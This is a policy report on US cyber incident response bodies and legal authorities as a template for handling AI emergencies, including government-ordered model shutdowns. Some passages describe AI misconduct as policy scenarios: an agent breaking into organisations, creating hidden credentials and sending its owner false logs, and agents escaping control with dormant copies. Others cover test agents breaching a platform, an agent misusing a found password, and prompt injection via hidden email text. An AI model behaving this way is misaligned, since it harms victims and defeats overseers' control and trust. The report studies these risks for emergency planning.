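# US cyber incident response as a model for a national AI emergency response

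## Sharing, coordinating and directing: what an emergency response body can do

When hackers hit a pipeline company or a hospital chain in the United States, a mix of federal agencies, standing committees and industry membership groups responds, rather than a single emergency service. Each has its own job and legal powers. The mix has been growing since 1998. Most of these bodies collect information, pass it on, or get other organisations to agree on a plan. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed adding an information-sharing center for AI, which would extend the same approach to that field.

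How far that approach would go in an AI emergency depends on which US official could order an AI system stopped and who would carry out the order. Such an emergency might begin when a system that thousands of companies rely on starts deleting their records or breaking into other firms' networks.

As of October 2026, no federal AI law named an official who could order an AI system halted. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviewed forty AI laws, standards and company policies from around the world and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. None of the American ones gives anyone the power to halt an AI system that is already running. President Trump's executive order on AI security, issued on June 2, 2026, recognises the risk from advanced models but does not specify who may order one halted.

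Ten days after that order, the government stopped two models anyway. The Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, barring foreign nationals from using its newest releases, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered even the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the restriction on June 30.

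The Commerce Department had used export-control law, which mostly governs what American companies may ship abroad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal footing plausible and noted that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, is more doubtful. It argues that users receive Fable's answers but never the model itself, and that Commerce has long treated comparable cloud services as outside these rules. A lawsuit filed on June 23 makes much the same argument. The best available answer to the practical question is therefore probably the Commerce Department, provided the system is American, it runs on its developer's servers, and no court decides that the order went too far.

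### What incident response means

Incident response is the organised effort to limit the damage once something has gone wrong with a computer system. The usual American template comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. An accounting firm following it might detect an intrusion when it notices someone logging in at three in the morning from a country where it has no staff. The firm contains the problem by locking the account and unplugging the machines the intruder touched. It then removes the cause by finding and deleting the program the intruder left behind, and recovers its files from a backup. Later, it reviews the incident to work out how the password leaked.

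*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies these steps to AI systems that have slipped out of human control. Containment there means cutting a system off from the computing power, networks and electricity it runs on. A contained system may still exist, but it can no longer operate freely. If responders relax the restrictions before they have removed the cause, the problem returns, and an AI system working against them might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines. Switching the system off is therefore only one step of the response. The paper is planning for extreme scenarios and does not draw on experience of them.

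Recovery is also difficult, because shutting down an AI system does damage too. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, reports that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it was shut down, a point British lawmakers had raised. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the technique that had worried the government. Maldonado complains that the two sides settled the matter in private letters and published no standard for what triggered or ended the shutdown. Aviation handles this better. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and let it fly again only after publishing a directive that listed the corrections every aircraft needed.

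### A ladder of powers

The organisations involved in this work have very different powers, which can be ranked from weakest to strongest.

1. Receive reports. On a London Underground train, the passenger alarm works this way between stations: it sends a message to the driver, who decides whether to stop or carry on to the next platform. Perez recounts what happened at Holland Park in 2013, when smoke filled a carriage. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.
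2. Share reports. A shopkeeper who has been handed a counterfeit bill texts the other shops on the street. Each owner decides what to do about it.
3. Convene the parties. Before a storm, a mayor gets the electric utility, the hospital and the school district into one room. They may agree on a plan, but each carries out its share under its own powers. This is what coordination means in the chapters of cyber policy that follow.
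4. Recommend action. Under California's refinery rules any employee may recommend shutting down a unit that looks dangerous. Only the qualified operator in charge may order it.
5. Compel reports. A doctor who diagnoses measles has to notify the health department, whether or not the patient or the doctor would like to.
6. Order the government's own networks. An employer can tell its staff to unplug their office computers. It cannot tell its customers to unplug theirs.
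7. Order a private company. The FAA's 737 MAX order barred US airlines from flying the plane, with immediate effect. Aircraft already in the air could finish the trip to their soonest planned landing.

Directive authority is the legal power to order a named party to do or stop something, with a penalty for refusing. Compelled reporting is a limited form of it, since a firm can be penalized for not reporting, but the duty ends once the firm has filed the report. California, New York and the European Union already require reports of certain AI incidents. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergency planning, objects that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it. Only directive authority, the seventh power, allows a response body to order the company whose system is causing the damage to act.

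Even there, the law is uneven. A federal workplace inspector who finds workers in imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order against dangerous air pollution, for up to sixty days, if a lawsuit is impracticable. The FAA can ground a plane without going to court. These powers differ mostly in speed, which matters a good deal if the thing to be stopped is software. But an agency with the power to act quickly may still be slow to use it. China grounded the 737 MAX on March 11, 2019, and European regulators followed on March 12. The FAA had all the authority it needed but did not ground the plane until March 13.

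Two events in June 2026 show the difference between recommending and ordering. Anthropic shut its models down because the Commerce Department ordered it to in a letter. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, delayed its GPT-5.6 model because the government asked, and complied under protest. Perez traces that delay to voluntary agreements between the company and the government, so OpenAI could presumably have refused without breaking a law. But the request may not have felt voluntary when the same government had just forced a competitor's product offline, and the legal difference between a request and an order would become visible only if a company refused.

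### Three kinds of AI emergency

Which of these powers would help depends on the kind of emergency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three scenarios for the federal government, each corresponding to a different kind.

In one scenario, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a private copy. This is an AI cybersecurity incident because the AI system is the target. It most resembles the emergencies that existing cyber bodies handle, since there is an intruder and a victim who wants help. The aftermath is unfamiliar, because the stolen copy will keep running even if the developer shuts down its own service.

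In another scenario, users get around a public model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons. This is misuse, in which people cause the harm using the AI system as a tool. The government's stated worry about Fable 5 was also about misuse, since it concerned a way of getting the model to help find and exploit software flaws. Measures to stop misuse can be fairly narrow. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that a provider can block a malicious user's internet address or cut off that user's access without disconnecting everyone else.

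The last is malfunction, which includes loss of control. It can happen without a human attacker, as when AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Misuse and malfunction are both AI-induced incidents, meaning that the use or failure of an AI system causes the harm. For an official giving orders, though, the more important distinction may be whether the system's owner can carry them out. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that misuse and ordinary system failure both have owners whom an official can order to act. In a loss of control, the owner may be willing to comply but unable to do so.

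Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe a malfunction must be. Gruetzemacher adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". He distinguishes accidental cases, such as automated systems interacting too quickly for people to intervene, from adversarial ones, in which the AI system intentionally undermines human control. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, sets a much lower threshold. Outside structured testing, a covered system need only pursue a goal its developer or operator did not intend. If an agent ignored its instructions on a bank's computers for an hour and the bank then switched it off without trouble, the incident could meet the bill's definition but would not meet the report's.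 Under a law that lets officials give orders once loss of control has occurred, the definition would in many cases decide whether they could do so.

### The main bodies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, collects reports, publishes warnings and can order civilian federal agencies to fix or disconnect their systems. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is a standing group for planning and sharing information with private companies. Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) are member-run bodies that let organisations in one sector, such as banks or electric utilities, exchange threat information. The AI Action Plan calls for a similar center for AI, an AI-ISAC. The FBI investigates whoever is behind an attack. When an incident is serious enough to need several agencies at once, they coordinate through a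 temporary committee called a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, under Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) of 2016.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, tests advanced AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, as is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls behind the June letter. The bureau is not an incident response body in any ordinary sense.

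### Five questions for any arrangement

An emergency response arrangement needs to establish who declares an emergency, who leads, who must report, who can give orders, and who can carry them out. It can establish one of these well and leave another out entirely. The June shutdown is a useful first case.

No one made a formal declaration in June, at least under a published test. The letter gave no specifics, and Anthropic says the government offered its evidence only verbally. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic described a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Without an agreed threshold, outsiders had little basis for judging either account.

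Leadership was also improvised. Commerce signed the letter, but the complaint seems to have gone to the White House first. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised the concerns there. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. This partly answers the question of who must report, since the warning that prompted the government to act apparently came from a well-connected business partner and not through any reporting rule. Two years earlier, Wasil and colleagues had asked for staffed hotlines, regular drills and a clearer division of responsibilities among agencies.

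The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) listed the export rules among the more promising existing powers, along with the Defense Production Act and the emergency economic powers that presidents use for sanctions. It concluded that a robust oversight regime would almost certainly need new legislation. The June order fits that conclusion fairly well. The law officials used worked for a couple of weeks against a company that chose to comply, which is weaker evidence that the law applies than a ruling would be.

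The order was easy to carry out because Anthropic ran the models on infrastructure it could control. Maldonado notes that a power to switch off models works fully only on models run this way. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. Control is often divided even when the weights stay private. Colgan and colleagues describe a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented data center. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates login credentials that nobody has listed, and sends its owner false logs.

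The same paper lists who would have to act as milder measures fail: the developer or cloud provider revokes access, the developer shuts down the model, the data center operator shuts down the facility, internet carriers cut its connections, and finally the utility cuts the power. In the rented data center, an order to the developer would go to a company that does not control the machines. An order to the utility might not stop the machines, because the building has backup power, which kept data centers running in two recent events when their grid connection failed.

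## 1998 to 2015: sector information-sharing centers and the choice of voluntary reporting

In May 1998, President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), a policy for protecting the computer systems behind the country's electricity, banking, telephones, transport and water. In a white paper explaining the directive, the Clinton Administration (1998) wrote that many of these systems had once been separate, and that automating and linking them had exposed them to new kinds of failure and attack. The administration also expected that enemies who could not defeat the American military would attack the economy instead. Clinton set a five-year deadline for the country to be able to protect these systems from deliberate attack.

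Private companies owned most critical infrastructure, and Clinton's 1998 policy demanded much less of them than of federal departments. Every department had 180 days to write a plan for protecting its own systems and two years to carry it out. Departments also had to share information about attacks with a new warning center at the FBI, as far as the law allowed. The policy encouraged companies to cooperate but did not require it. The FBI center could send them warnings and advice, which they were free to ignore. The White House official who coordinated the policy had no power to direct either departments or companies.

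### Why the government asked instead of ordering

The administration preferred that companies take part voluntarily, partly because its plan depended on their cooperation. The companies ran the systems and held the information about attacks on them. The administration wanted a partnership that was "genuine, mutual and cooperative".

The rest was economic policy. The administration wanted to avoid new regulation and new duties that companies would have to pay for themselves. It preferred market incentives and would regulate only after "a material failure of the market" to protect people's health, safety or well-being. Even then, agencies first had to look for alternatives, such as paying companies to improve their security or giving them better information.

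But the white paper never defines a material failure or names an official to decide whether one has happened. A water company that skimped on security for ten years and was lucky would look much like one that had spent its money well. The government could still regulate in principle, but there was no agreement on what would prompt it to do so.

Clinton instead offered industry the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). The directive describes a single center for the whole private sector, but industries built their own, and banks and electricity companies both started theirs in 1999. The administration left the design to the companies and suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as a model. An ISAC would collect reports, spot patterns and share what it learned, and it would have no regulatory or police role.

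The comparison with the CDC leaves out something important. PDD-63 copied the center without the doctors' duty to report, which keeps it supplied.

The administration knew that companies had reasons not to share information, so it ordered studies of whether sharing could expose them to lawsuits, which existing laws discouraged it, and how to protect trade secrets. Three years later, the Congressional Research Service (2001) still listed the private sector's willingness to share as an open issue. Congress passed its main law to encourage sharing in 2015.

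### One report's path through the financial center

Suppose a bank that belongs to the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) discovers that an intruder got into its network when someone opened a fake invoice emailed to its payroll staff. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* allow the bank to report the attack but do not require it to do so.

If the bank does report it, the route is short:

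1. The bank submits what it found through the center's sharing application, by email, or directly to the center's intelligence staff. It might send the invoice file, the address the email came from and the server the intruder's program contacted.
2. Software confirms that the report came from a real member and pulls out the technical traces. The center keeps the bank's name off the resulting alert unless the bank explicitly agrees to be named.
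3. The center checks the traces against earlier reports and commercial databases, and analysts assess the submission. They might find that two other banks reported the same server last week.
4. A label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a color code for confidential information, limits who may see the report. Red keeps it to the people who first received it. Amber lets a member pass it to its own staff who need it and to contractors who protect the firm. Green allows sharing with trusted partners outside the membership, and white allows publication. A report with no label counts as amber.
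5. The center sends an alert to groups of members, sorted by things like region and membership level. Members can also pay for a feed that goes straight into their security software, which could block the server before anyone has read the alert.

The center cannot require its members to act on the alert. A bank in Oregon that receives it can block the server, wait, or do nothing. Members also don't have to submit reports, though leaking an amber report breaks the membership agreement.

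The government may never hear about the attack. Regulators cannot use the center's channels, except for authorised staff who need the information for purposes such as protecting their own agency's systems. The center keeps two liaisons with CISA but gives the agency a member's information only with that member's explicit permission. This probably makes banks more willing to report, but it also means that federal officials need each bank's consent to work out how many banks an attack has reached.

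The center's antitrust rules would be awkward to apply in some AI emergencies. If a vendor's AI agent began deleting customer records at a dozen banks, the center could circulate the evidence quickly, but its staff may not recommend a coordinated boycott of any company or product. As a security measure, they could probably advise members to disconnect the faulty agent until the vendor fixes it, but they could not advise them all to drop the vendor.

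### The electricity center and its regulator

The electricity sector's center, the E-ISAC, does similar work but sits inside the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the nonprofit that writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid's power plants and high-voltage lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees NERC. Fines for breaking the standards can exceed a million dollars a day for each violation.

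A utility that reports a break-in to the E-ISAC is therefore reporting to colleagues of the people who could fine it. E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) tries to reassure members by stating that the center does no compliance reviews, stays separate from NERC's enforcement staff, and removes identifying details before it distributes a report widely. NERC told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that its code of conduct forbids E-ISAC staff from sharing information about potential violations.

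Some outsiders still have concerns about the arrangement. A group continuing the work of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2019 to rethink cyber policy, concluded that the way the sector organises its information sharing may be a hindrance, and called this "an obstacle without an obvious solution". If the E-ISAC were taken out of NERC, it would probably lose funding and relationships that its services depend on.

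Electricity companies also have mandatory reporting duties, which a voluntary tip does not satisfy. According to ReliabilityFirst's *Incident Response and Incident Management* (2020), guidance from one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, a company has one hour to report a qualifying cyber incident and until the end of the next calendar day to report an attempt. These reports go to the E-ISAC and the federal government.

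The number of reports such a duty produces depends on how it defines an incident. An earlier version of the standard covered only incidents that had compromised or disrupted a task the grid relied on, and in 2016 companies reported none. That year, the federal team that helped industrial firms with cyberattacks responded to 59 incidents in the energy sector. That sector also includes oil and gas, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but the lack of reports plainly did not reflect how often hackers tried to attack. FERC ordered a broader rule in 2018, over objections that it would discourage voluntary reports.

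NERC also sends alerts, whose names suggest more authority than they have. ReliabilityFirst's *NERC Alert* describes three levels. An Industry Advisory is purely informational and needs no reply. A Recommendation to Industry suggests specific steps and requires a response. NERC's board must approve an Essential Action, the highest level, before it goes out.

The most recent Essential Action is NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a May alert about the strain that data centers put on the grid. Companies that received it had to acknowledge it within a week and report by August 3 on what they were doing about its seven recommended actions. The report required answers to 33 questions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), a law firm's analysis.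 But the alert states that it "does not create a mandatory obligation" to take any of the actions and that NERC will not penalize companies that decline.

An Essential Action requires companies to report, but the actions it lists are only recommended. To make them binding, NERC would have to write them into a reliability standard. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) blurs this distinction by saying that companies "must implement" the same seven actions, but the alert's own wording is the better guide to the law.

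NERC issued the alert after seeing large customers cut their power use, and the grid oscillate, within seconds. That leaves operators little or no time to react. An official who ordered several large AI data centers off the grid at once might cause the same problem. The alert recommends that grid operators set up direct communication with data centers and send them instructions to prevent emergencies. But NERC sent the alert only to grid planners and operators, because it was still working on a category that would let it register data centers.

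Congress did create one power to give orders in this sector. Under a December 2015 law, the Secretary of Energy can order the companies that run critical parts of the grid to take emergency measures once the President declares a grid security emergency in writing. The definition of such an emergency covers solar storms and physical attacks but otherwise centers on malicious acts, so an AI system that disrupted the grid without anyone directing it might not qualify.

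### What the 2015 Sharing Act protects

The same month, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Sharing Act), which it has since let lapse and revived. The Act dealt with most of the worries that Clinton's officials had set out to study in 1998. It does not make anyone share. It removes reasons not to, and four of its protections matter most:

- **Liability.** Nobody can successfully sue a company for sharing threat information in the way the Act lays out. To get this protection for a report to the federal government, a company generally has to use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. Customers can still sue over the breach itself.
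- **Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange threat information and help each other deal with a threat. They may not use the occasion to fix prices.
- **Public records.** A reporter or a rival cannot obtain the shared information through the Freedom of Information Act or its state equivalents.
- **Regulatory use.** Agencies may not use what a company shares to take enforcement action against its lawful activities. They may use it to inform new rules on the security of computer systems.

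The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) sets out three conditions for these protections. The information must be a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure, the company must be sharing it for a cybersecurity purpose, and the company must first remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Sharing outside these conditions is not automatically illegal, but the Act does not protect the company when it does so.

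A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat or a security weakness. The definition covers signs that someone is probing a system, ways of defeating a security control, ways of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, and the harm an incident caused. Under the guidance, a newspaper whose website is flooded with hostile traffic can share the addresses the traffic comes from. A software company can share a flaw it finds in its own product, even if nobody has exploited it.

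A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a filter that blocks a malicious file. Congress excluded measures that destroy or substantially harm another organisation's system without its consent. A company under attack from an AI agent running on someone else's servers could therefore use the Act to share a way of blocking the agent, but the Act would not allow it to break into those servers and switch the agent off.

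### An AI malfunction with no attacker

Whether a report of an AI failure would count as an indicator depends on the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat. The definition covers an action on or through a computer system that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice lawyers read this as excluding authorised activity that happens to cause harm. Their example is someone who uses so much bandwidth that the network slows down for others.

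Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent tidy up its appointment records, and the agent misreads an instruction and deletes 40,000 of them. The agent had permission to delete records, it bypassed no security control, and no attacker was involved. This looks much like the bandwidth example, so a report of it would probably fall outside the Act. Other hospitals using the same agent would badly want to know about the deletion, but the hospital's lawyer could not promise protection from lawsuits and might advise waiting to tell them.

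Suppose the hospital's AI agent finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to reach records it was supposed to leave alone. The hospital can describe a method of defeating a security control, which is one of the categories the Act lists. The definition doesn't require that a person carry out the method. An AI agent's break-in at another company fits the definition even more easily, because the victim sees something very like an ordinary intrusion.

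A weakness in the agent is also easier to report than a mistake it makes. If hidden text in an email can make the agent ignore its restrictions, that is plausibly a security vulnerability, which the Act defines as any attribute of a system or procedure that could help defeat a security control. The hospital could share the vulnerability before anything went wrong.

The Act therefore fits AI incidents that resemble hacking, but not those in which an AI system does damage using access its owner gave it. The guidance does not have the force of law, so a court could read the definition more broadly, but a company deciding whether to warn its competitors needs an answer sooner than a court could give one. Congress could fix this by adding AI malfunctions to the information that companies may share under the same protections.

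### How well voluntary sharing works

Confidentiality makes the ISACs hard for outsiders to judge. E-ISAC publishes praise from its members, including one who calls it "the gold standard" and another who credits it with a significant reduction in incidents at several sites. The center chose these testimonials and gives no figures to support them, so they show little more than that some members value the service.

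The federal government's own sharing system, Automated Indicator Sharing, is easier to assess because the 2015 Sharing Act requires inspectors general to review how agencies carry it out. The system passes indicators between government computers and those of participating organisations. The results have been disappointing. Nextgov, a news site covering federal technology, reported in June 2018 that only six non-federal organisations were sending indicators, while well over a hundred were receiving them.

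The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the system had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. The office had also found problems with quality, which can matter more than volume because one timely warning can be more useful than many outdated addresses. In 2020 it reported that the indicators often lacked the context that recipients needed to act on them.

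There is less evidence on speed. Only the mandatory reports have deadlines. FS-ISAC's rules set none for members to submit reports or for the center to send alerts. The E-ISAC has staff on call around the clock and urges members to share incomplete information early and correct it later. This advice is sensible, but a cautious legal department can overrule it.

The incentives explain much of this. The bank in Ohio spends staff time on its report and risks the news getting out, while most of the benefit goes to other banks. Each member does best if everyone else reports and it only listens. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) analyzes this problem for ISACs and finds that sharing can improve security for everyone, but that without an added incentive each firm will try to free-ride on the others.

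FS-ISAC gently encourages sharing by giving members who share actively a better chance of a seat on the committees that set the sector's threat level. It also accepts that some participants will only receive information. American banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can sign up just for critical warnings. That is a reasonable choice for a credit union with one technician, which may have little to report even though an attack could do it serious harm.

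The federal government cannot apply even that much pressure. The 2015 Sharing Act does not let agencies reserve their best information for companies that contribute, which would be the obvious way to get more reports. The restriction is meant to keep a voluntary system from becoming compulsory in practice. As a result, a large company can legally take every indicator the government sends and never send one back.

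## 2016: Presidential Policy Directive 41 and who leads in a major cyber incident

The 2015 Sharing Act does not settle which agency should respond once an attack is under way, or who leads when several do. President Obama addressed these questions in PPD-41 on July 26, 2016. According to Defense Daily, a trade publication, he was building on lessons from two major hacks, of Sony's entertainment business and the federal government's personnel records.

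A newer hack was in the news that week, after emails from the Democratic National Committee appeared on WikiLeaks the Friday before. CircleID's *United States Issues Cyber Incident Coordination Policy* (2016) quotes Ellen Nakashima of the Washington Post, who noted that the directive left out how the government should respond to such an attack, whether with sanctions, indictments or public blame. PPD-41, the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), mostly assigns jobs within the government. It is a president's instruction to federal agencies and creates no duties for private companies.

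### What counts as a cyber incident

PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, the information on them, or the infrastructure they control. For example, data may be wrong, visible to the wrong people, or unavailable to the right people. An exploitable weakness may also count as an incident.

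The definition does not require an attacker. The directive's preamble lists "malicious activity, malfunction, human error, and acts of nature" as risks to the country's networks. The hospital AI agent that deletes appointment records by mistake causes a cyber incident under PPD-41, because the hospital has lost information it needs. The 2015 Sharing Act probably does not cover that mistake.

A cyber incident is significant if it is likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. The harm need not have happened yet. Related incidents can also qualify as a group, so an AI agent that deleted a few hundred records at each of a thousand clinics could meet the test even if no single clinic's loss did.

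The definition would cover some AI emergencies and miss others. It would cover the theft of a model's weights, which is a breach of confidentiality, and AI agents breaking into another company's servers, which endangers those servers. But if someone uses a chatbot to help design a biological weapon, no computer is in danger, so the event is probably not a cyber incident, even if many lives are at stake. CISA adopted a narrower definition for AI in its January 2025 playbook.

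A software malfunction can qualify under the definition for a national response, but the government designed that response mainly around hackers. The directive puts the FBI in charge of investigations because a foreign government might be involved. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) describes the government's severity scale as a way to rate reports of threats and "observed malicious cyber activity".

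### Who leads

The directive divides the federal response into three jobs that run at the same time, each with its own lead agency:

- **Threat response** means investigating and disrupting whoever caused the incident. The Justice Department leads, through the FBI and a joint task force that the FBI hosts. They collect evidence, identify the culprit and look for other victims.
- **Asset response** means helping the victim protect and restore its systems. The Department of Homeland Security leads, through a cyber center whose role now belongs to CISA. Its staff also work out who else has the same weakness and whether the damage could spread.
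- **Intelligence support** means working out what is known about the threat and what is missing. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads.

The victim does the fourth job, which is to keep itself operating and may include dealing with customers, employees, lawyers, regulators and reporters. A federal agency handles this work itself when it is the victim. The federal government typically leaves a private company to do the same, but keeps itself informed. The White House conceded in its fact sheet that this work may well matter most to the victim.

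The FBI may want an infected server left untouched as evidence, while CISA may want to help the company get it running again. If the company wipes the server to get back to work, it may erase the evidence of who broke in. The directive calls for responders to balance investigation and security against the need to restore normal operations quickly, but it has no rule for which should take priority.

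PPD-41 names a lead agency for each job in the response but no overall commander. Each lead agency organises work that involves several agencies, coordinates it with the other jobs, deals with the victim, and recommends further resources or action to the White House when necessary.

### Three levels of coordination

The Cyber Response Group at the White House settles policy. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) makes the president's cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, the group's chair. The usual members are senior officials from the departments of State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, along with the military's Joint Chiefs, the FBI and the main intelligence agencies. The chair can invite the Federal Communications Commission, an independent regulator, if an incident seems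 to call for it.

The group meets regularly, not just in emergencies. It follows major incidents, settles questions that lower-level bodies cannot, and plans what the government will tell the public. When a decision needs more senior officials, the group makes a recommendation to the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, where the departments' second-ranking officials meet. The cabinet secretaries sit on the more senior Principals Committee.

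The Cyber UCG runs the response to a single incident. It normally includes the three lead agencies and the department responsible for the affected sector, such as the Treasury for banks or the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for hospitals. States, foreign governments and companies can take part when needed. The group agrees on priorities, shares intelligence and tries to keep everyone's public statements consistent. If the incident also has physical effects, such as a blackout, the group joins the officials managing them.

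A Cyber UCG dissolves when the response no longer needs more than one agency, or when the lead agencies can return to their normal procedures. The chair of the Cyber Response Group then orders a review of how the UCG performed, with a report due within 30 days. Agencies must revise their plans as the report warrants.

At the third level, in the field, FBI agents and Homeland Security technicians who visit a victim have to coordinate with each other and with the victim, and they may work from the victim's offices.

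### What brings a Cyber UCG together

There are five ways to form one, all of which require a significant cyber incident:

1. The Principals Committee directs it.
2. The Deputies Committee directs it.
3. The Cyber Response Group directs it.
4. Two or more federal agencies that generally take part in the Cyber Response Group request it. The departments responsible for the affected sectors count.
5. The incident affects an infrastructure owner or operator on whom the Secretary of Homeland Security has already made a finding. The finding is that a cyber incident there could reasonably lead to catastrophic regional or national effects.

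The last of these is automatic and depends on which organisation the incident affects, so the incident itself need not be catastrophic. A significant but fairly contained incident at a listed power company would require a Cyber UCG, while a worse one at an unlisted software firm would lead to one only if federal officials acted to form it. The automatic trigger would cover an AI developer only if the Secretary had identified it in this way.

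The directive does not require a Cyber UCG for every significant incident, although the fact sheet implies that each one gets one. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2016), which fills in many of the directive's details, says only that the government "may form" one. It formed one, for example, after the SolarWinds espionage campaign came to light in December 2020. A governor, a hospital or a software company cannot form one. The FBI cannot form one on its own either, but it needs only one other agency to agree.

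### The severity scale

The White House released a severity scale with the directive so that agencies would describe the severity of incidents in the same terms. An incident at level 3 or above counts as "significant."

| Level | What the incident does |
|---|---|
| 5, Emergency | Imminently threatens critical services on a wide scale, the national government, or American lives |
| 4, Severe | Is likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national or economic security, foreign relations, or civil liberties |
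| 3, High | Is likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these or on public confidence |
| 2, Medium | May have an impact on any of these |
| 1, Low | Is unlikely to have an impact on any of these |
| 0 | Is unconfirmed or of no consequence |

The scale has no numerical thresholds for deaths, financial losses or computers affected. A level 2 incident "may" have an impact, while a level 3 incident is "likely" to, and the directive's procedures for major incidents apply only from level 3 up. The impact is described as "demonstrable" at level 3 and "significant" at level 4, which is confusing because level 3 incidents are already called significant.

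The Christian Science Monitor asked Herbert Lin, a member of a presidential commission on cybersecurity, to rate the Democratic National Committee hack. Lin, who first saw the scale when it was made public, put the hack between orange (level 3) and red (level 4). He was unsure largely because of the politics. He said people would disagree about whether the country was less stable depending on who won the election. An AI incident that damaged public trust but broke no machines would probably be hard to rate for the same reason.

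Under the 2016 plan, the cyber centers of the three lead agencies jointly rate an incident's severity. They may ask companies and ISACs how serious it appears within their sector. The plan expects the government to learn of many incidents from victims who choose to report them, so agencies can rate an incident quickly only if someone tells them about it promptly.

The scale also has a column for "observed actions", with entries such as "engagement", "presence" and "effect". CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023) link this kind of information to an intelligence framework for describing cyber threats. The labels suit an intruder who approaches a network, gets in and does damage, but they are less useful for a bad software update, where the damage comes first.

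The federal center that coordinates disaster relief numbers its levels in the opposite order from the cyber scale, with level 1 the worst. The 2016 plan includes a chart to translate between the two, on which a level 5 cyber incident corresponds to a level 1 disaster. An official who heard only "level 1" could misjudge the severity and prepare for the wrong thing.

### What the directive withholds

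PPD-41 gives a Cyber UCG no authority of its own. Under the directive, the group exists to produce "unity of effort" and is "not to alter agency authorities or leadership, oversight, or command responsibilities". Agencies also keep operational control of their own people and equipment unless their heads agree otherwise. So if the group wants FBI forensic specialists at a data center in Nevada, the FBI decides whether to send them.

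Part of this was unavoidable, because a president cannot use a policy directive to give an agency power over private companies that Congress has not granted. But Obama could have put one agency in charge of the others, as far as the law allowed, and he chose not to. That probably made the directive easier for the FBI, the military and the intelligence agencies to accept, since none had to take orders from another. However, disagreements have to go up to the White House, which takes time.

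The same restraint applies to the government's own computers. If an incident disrupts several federal agencies and one of them wants to switch a damaged system back on, the White House budget office and the agencies leading threat and asset response must give it a joint written recommendation, with any conditions they think necessary. But the agency that owns the system makes the decision. CISA's power to give civilian agencies binding orders comes from a statute, not from PPD-41.

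Under the directive, responders also "generally will defer to affected entities in notifying other affected private sector entities". The word "generally" allows exceptions, and the government can make a public statement when an important federal interest requires it, coordinating with the victim as far as possible. The rule makes sense because companies that expect publicity are less likely to call. But other companies at risk may need the warning before the victim is ready to give it.

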